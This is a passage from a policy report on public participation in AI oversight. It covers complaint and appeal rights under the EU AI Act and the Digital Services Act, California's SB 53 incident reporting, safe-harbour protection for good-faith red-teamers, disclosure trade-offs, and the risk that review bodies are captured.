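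The right to complain under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act falls short of this standard. Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but the article sets no deadline for a reply and does not require them to give the complainant reasons. On its page about the complaints tool, the Commission promises a reference number and a notice if a complaint falls outside its remit. Whistleblowers, by contrast, should hear about follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

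Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people who complain to a regulator can go to court if they hear nothing about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months. *EU AI Act Decoded*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, describes the rights in the AI Act as limited compared with those in the GDPR. The Commission could voluntarily answer ordinary complainants within three months, the same time limit that applies to whistleblowers.

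### Appeals for people wrongly excluded

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act also gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes their content or suspends their account. The platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Operators of ratings and votes could adopt the same rules for contributors they exclude.

Appeals repair only a small part of the damage from a poor detector, because many people never appeal. The sensitive detector in the earlier example flagged 1,980 honest accounts. If 20% of their owners appeal and reviewers decide 90% of those cases correctly, about 356 people regain access and 1,624 remain excluded. Those who appeal are likely to have more time and confidence. Operators should therefore also re-examine a random sample of unchallenged exclusions.

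Failure to confirm a message is weak evidence of fraud. Most of the supposed senders whom the Los Angeles air-quality regulator contacted never replied. A rule that discounted unconfirmed messages would have excluded theirs without establishing whether they were fraudulent.

An appeal that restores someone's vote a month after an election comes too late to affect what voters saw. The operator can leave disputed votes out of the first result, mark that result as provisional and publish how it would change if those votes were counted.

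### Pay and support

California's utilities regulator has a programme that pays individuals and groups for contributing to its decisions if taking part would otherwise cause them financial hardship. They must also show that their contribution was substantial. The utilities' customers ultimately bear the cost. The programme helps residents challenge a company that can afford its own lawyers and engineers, but they must do the work before they know whether they will be paid. A similar programme for AI could pay part of the money in advance.

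Rewards for each finding can backfire, as they did for curl and at the second DEF CON event. Participants may also need support more than a reward. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators who said the material they reviewed had harmed their mental health. Volunteers who search for violent or sexual outputs face similar material but have no employer they could sue. An organiser can pay for counselling, warn volunteers about what they may see and let them choose other subjects.

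### Protection for good-faith testers

People who probe a model for failures may break its terms of service, which often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith and in line with disclosure rules. The promise about accounts matters because a company can end a study by closing the researcher's account, without going to court.

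In 2022, the United States Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal law on computer crime. This helps, but companies can still sue, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements using data that volunteers collected through a browser extension. Facebook said it was protecting privacy and complying with an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

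Legal protection needs limits, or any attacker could claim to be a tester. A company could protect people who avoid other users' data, collect no more than they need to prove a fault, and tell the company before they publish. The researchers who cast only tie votes on Chatbot Arena showed similar restraint. Tests of preference feedback need a separate copy of the system, since a false rating in live training may be hard to remove. Testers also need to act in good faith toward users, not just the company. The Zurich researchers who posted on Reddit under invented identities deceived the forum's members, and a promise of legal protection from Reddit could not have replaced their consent.

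### How much to publish

Because X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, outsiders have been able to test the system for weaknesses and trace suspicious accounts. An attacker can use the same material to find notes close to the threshold and estimate how many ratings it would take to move them across it.

Secrecy is a poor way to prevent manipulation, because weaknesses such as vulnerability to faked agreement between camps exist whether or not X publishes anything. If X kept the system secret, it would depend on insiders to find the fault, and they would have to be free to report it.

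Operators can also publish after a delay or give access only to researchers who pass a vetting process.

| | Full publication | Delayed publication | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look for flaws | Anyone, at once | Anyone, after the delay | People whom a gatekeeper approves |
| What an attacker learns | The current state of a vote and how close it is | How earlier votes worked | Little, unless somebody leaks |
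| Main weakness | Exposes participants and close contests | Leaves an attack unseen until the data appear | The gatekeeper may favour friendly researchers |
| Most suitable material | Rules, code, final totals, reasons for decisions | Individual votes; details of an unrepaired flaw | Private conversations, account data, detection methods |

Delayed publication worked reasonably well for Chatbot Arena, which began adding defences before the team from Google and four universities published its findings. The delay should have a fixed limit, so that a company can't keep a fault secret by never repairing it. Ninety days is a common limit in software security.

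Vetted access is necessary for material that could identify people, but outsiders still need some way to check the data. Facebook admitted in 2021 that a dataset it had given to approved researchers left out about half of its American users. An Italian researcher had noticed the problem by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published. Under the Digital Services Act, regulators instead of platforms now vet researchers who ask the largest platforms for data on systemic risks. That removes one conflict of interest, but a platform can still supply faulty data.

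The best arrangement is probably a mix of public and restricted disclosure. An operator could publish its rules immediately, release individual votes under changing pseudonyms after the result, and let vetted researchers measure how often its fraud detector wrongly flags honest people.

### The law in December 2026

Several laws now give the public a formal part in oversight, but few have a public record of use.

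| Law | In force | Known use | Still on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 85 | Since 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's complaint tool is open | A working complaint route in some countries; most duties for high-risk systems |
| Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Since February 2024 for most platforms | Platforms must publish how often they suspend people | Any equivalent for reports sent directly to AI developers |
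| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | No official summary yet | Annual summaries, which begin in 2027 |
| American rules on false comments | General laws against deception | Settlements in New York | A federal duty to verify who commented |

#### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces from the consolidated law of July 2026, lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the relevant authority, even if they are not victims themselves. The AI Office handles systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and AI inside very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, so if a town bought its housing-benefit chatbot from a company that used somebody else's model, residents would normally complain to the national authority.

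The national authority responsible for supervising AI may not exist yet. In November 2026, six of the EU's 27 members had not named one, and ten more had made only a provisional decision, according to Politico reporting relayed by the Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. The deadline was August 2025. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that new rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in Denmark in August, before the government had appointed a supervisor. The chair of the country's Data Ethics Council said that citizens who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

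The law also gives people limited grounds for complaint for now. Most duties for high-risk systems, which include many that affect access to jobs and public benefits, will not apply until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will not apply until August 2028. A recently added ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) notes that people can complain to an authority or go to court.

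The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Uuk reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Neither account links these steps to a complaint from the public, so they are evidence that supervision is active but not that Article 85 works.

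#### Abusive notices

Article 23 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*) requires platforms to stop processing notices and complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms may do this only for a reasonable period, after a warning and a case-by-case assessment. They must consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the notices the person sent, the seriousness of the abuse and, where possible, the person's intent.

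"Manifestly" is a demanding condition because, according to the law's preamble, a layperson must be able to see without substantive analysis that the notice is unfounded. This protects honest people who make mistakes, but does little against plausible AI-written reports that take an expert half an hour to disprove. An attacker who spreads such reports over hundreds of accounts may also avoid sending them frequently from any one account.

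The article covers notices to online platforms about illegal content and complaints about the platforms' decisions, so a developer that receives false fault reports about its chatbot would have to write its own rule. The article's warning, time limit and individual assessment are a good starting point.

#### Incident reports in California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents. Developers of the most advanced models must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

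The law requires the office to review reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. The office does not have to send members of the public a reasoned answer. Critical incidents are also a narrow category, centred on catastrophic harm, stolen or altered models that cause injury, and loss of control, so someone given the wrong deadline for a benefit would have to complain elsewhere.

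The office can publish only anonymised, aggregated information in its annual summaries, the first of which is due in 2027. These will show something about the number and type of incidents, but readers may not be able to tell whether a particular company fixed a fault. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but outside testers get no comparable protection.

#### False comments

In the United States, a general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly deceive a federal agency about something that matters to its work, and states have their own laws against deception. In 2021 and 2023, New York's attorney general reached settlements with six companies over fake comments submitted to a 2017 consultation on internet rules. The first settlements came four years after the consultation, so they may deter other companies but could not help officials assess the comments at the time.

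California's SB 1159 deals with AI and public participation more directly, but ordinary California statutes enacted in 2026 don't take effect until January 2027, so it is too early to judge how agencies will use it.

### When safeguards become an excuse

An organisation that dislikes criticism can call its critics a coordinated campaign. It can also make its submission form longer or demand documents that poor people are less likely to have. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overwhelmed agencies to add such hurdles and, in extreme cases, to narrow their legal duty to respond.

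The excuse that a wave of complaints is an organized campaign is persuasive because some waves are. After the 2020 American election, activists sent so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to divert staff from running elections. An agency that has dealt with such a campaign may, in good faith, mistake the next wave of genuine complaints for another one.

Any safeguard against manipulation can be misused to reject genuine input, but an operator can make this abuse easier to detect. It can set the grounds for rejection before a controversy begins and publish how many inputs it rejects on each ground. Somebody outside the organisation can then re-examine a random sample of the rejected inputs. If the operator rejected 2,000 inputs and 30 out of a sample of 100 turn out to be genuine, about 600 of the 2,000 probably were.

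It also helps to separate a person's vote from the evidence they supply. A resident who fails an identity check may have to be excluded from a binding vote, but an official can still check the resident's report that the chatbot gives the wrong deadline. Refusing to check that report does not protect the organisation against false votes.

### When reviewers are captured

Review bodies can come to favour the companies they review, because they depend on those companies for technical information and their staff may hope to work there later. Organised campaigners can also take over a review body, especially if few other people apply for its seats.

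Divided control offers some protection. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission outside advice, elected two co-chairs in November 2026 for two-year terms, one from a digital rights organisation and the other from an AI company. Even with equal seats, however, a company can assign paid staff to an issue that a small charity has to follow in its spare time. Public funding for the poorer side and a rule that members disclose who pays them would help.

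A captured review body can be worse than none if it persuades people that somebody is looking after their interests. Abiri calls the general danger legitimacy-washing. He cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which Chinese respondents considered policies, including online censorship, more legitimate when the policies had a legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. So public trust in a review body is weak evidence that the body restrains anyone.

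The oversight body's record against the developer, including how often it finds fault and whether the developer then changes anything, is more informative. But if the body never rules against the developer, it may be captured, or the developer may be unusually careful. Outsiders can tell which only if they can examine some of the cases themselves.
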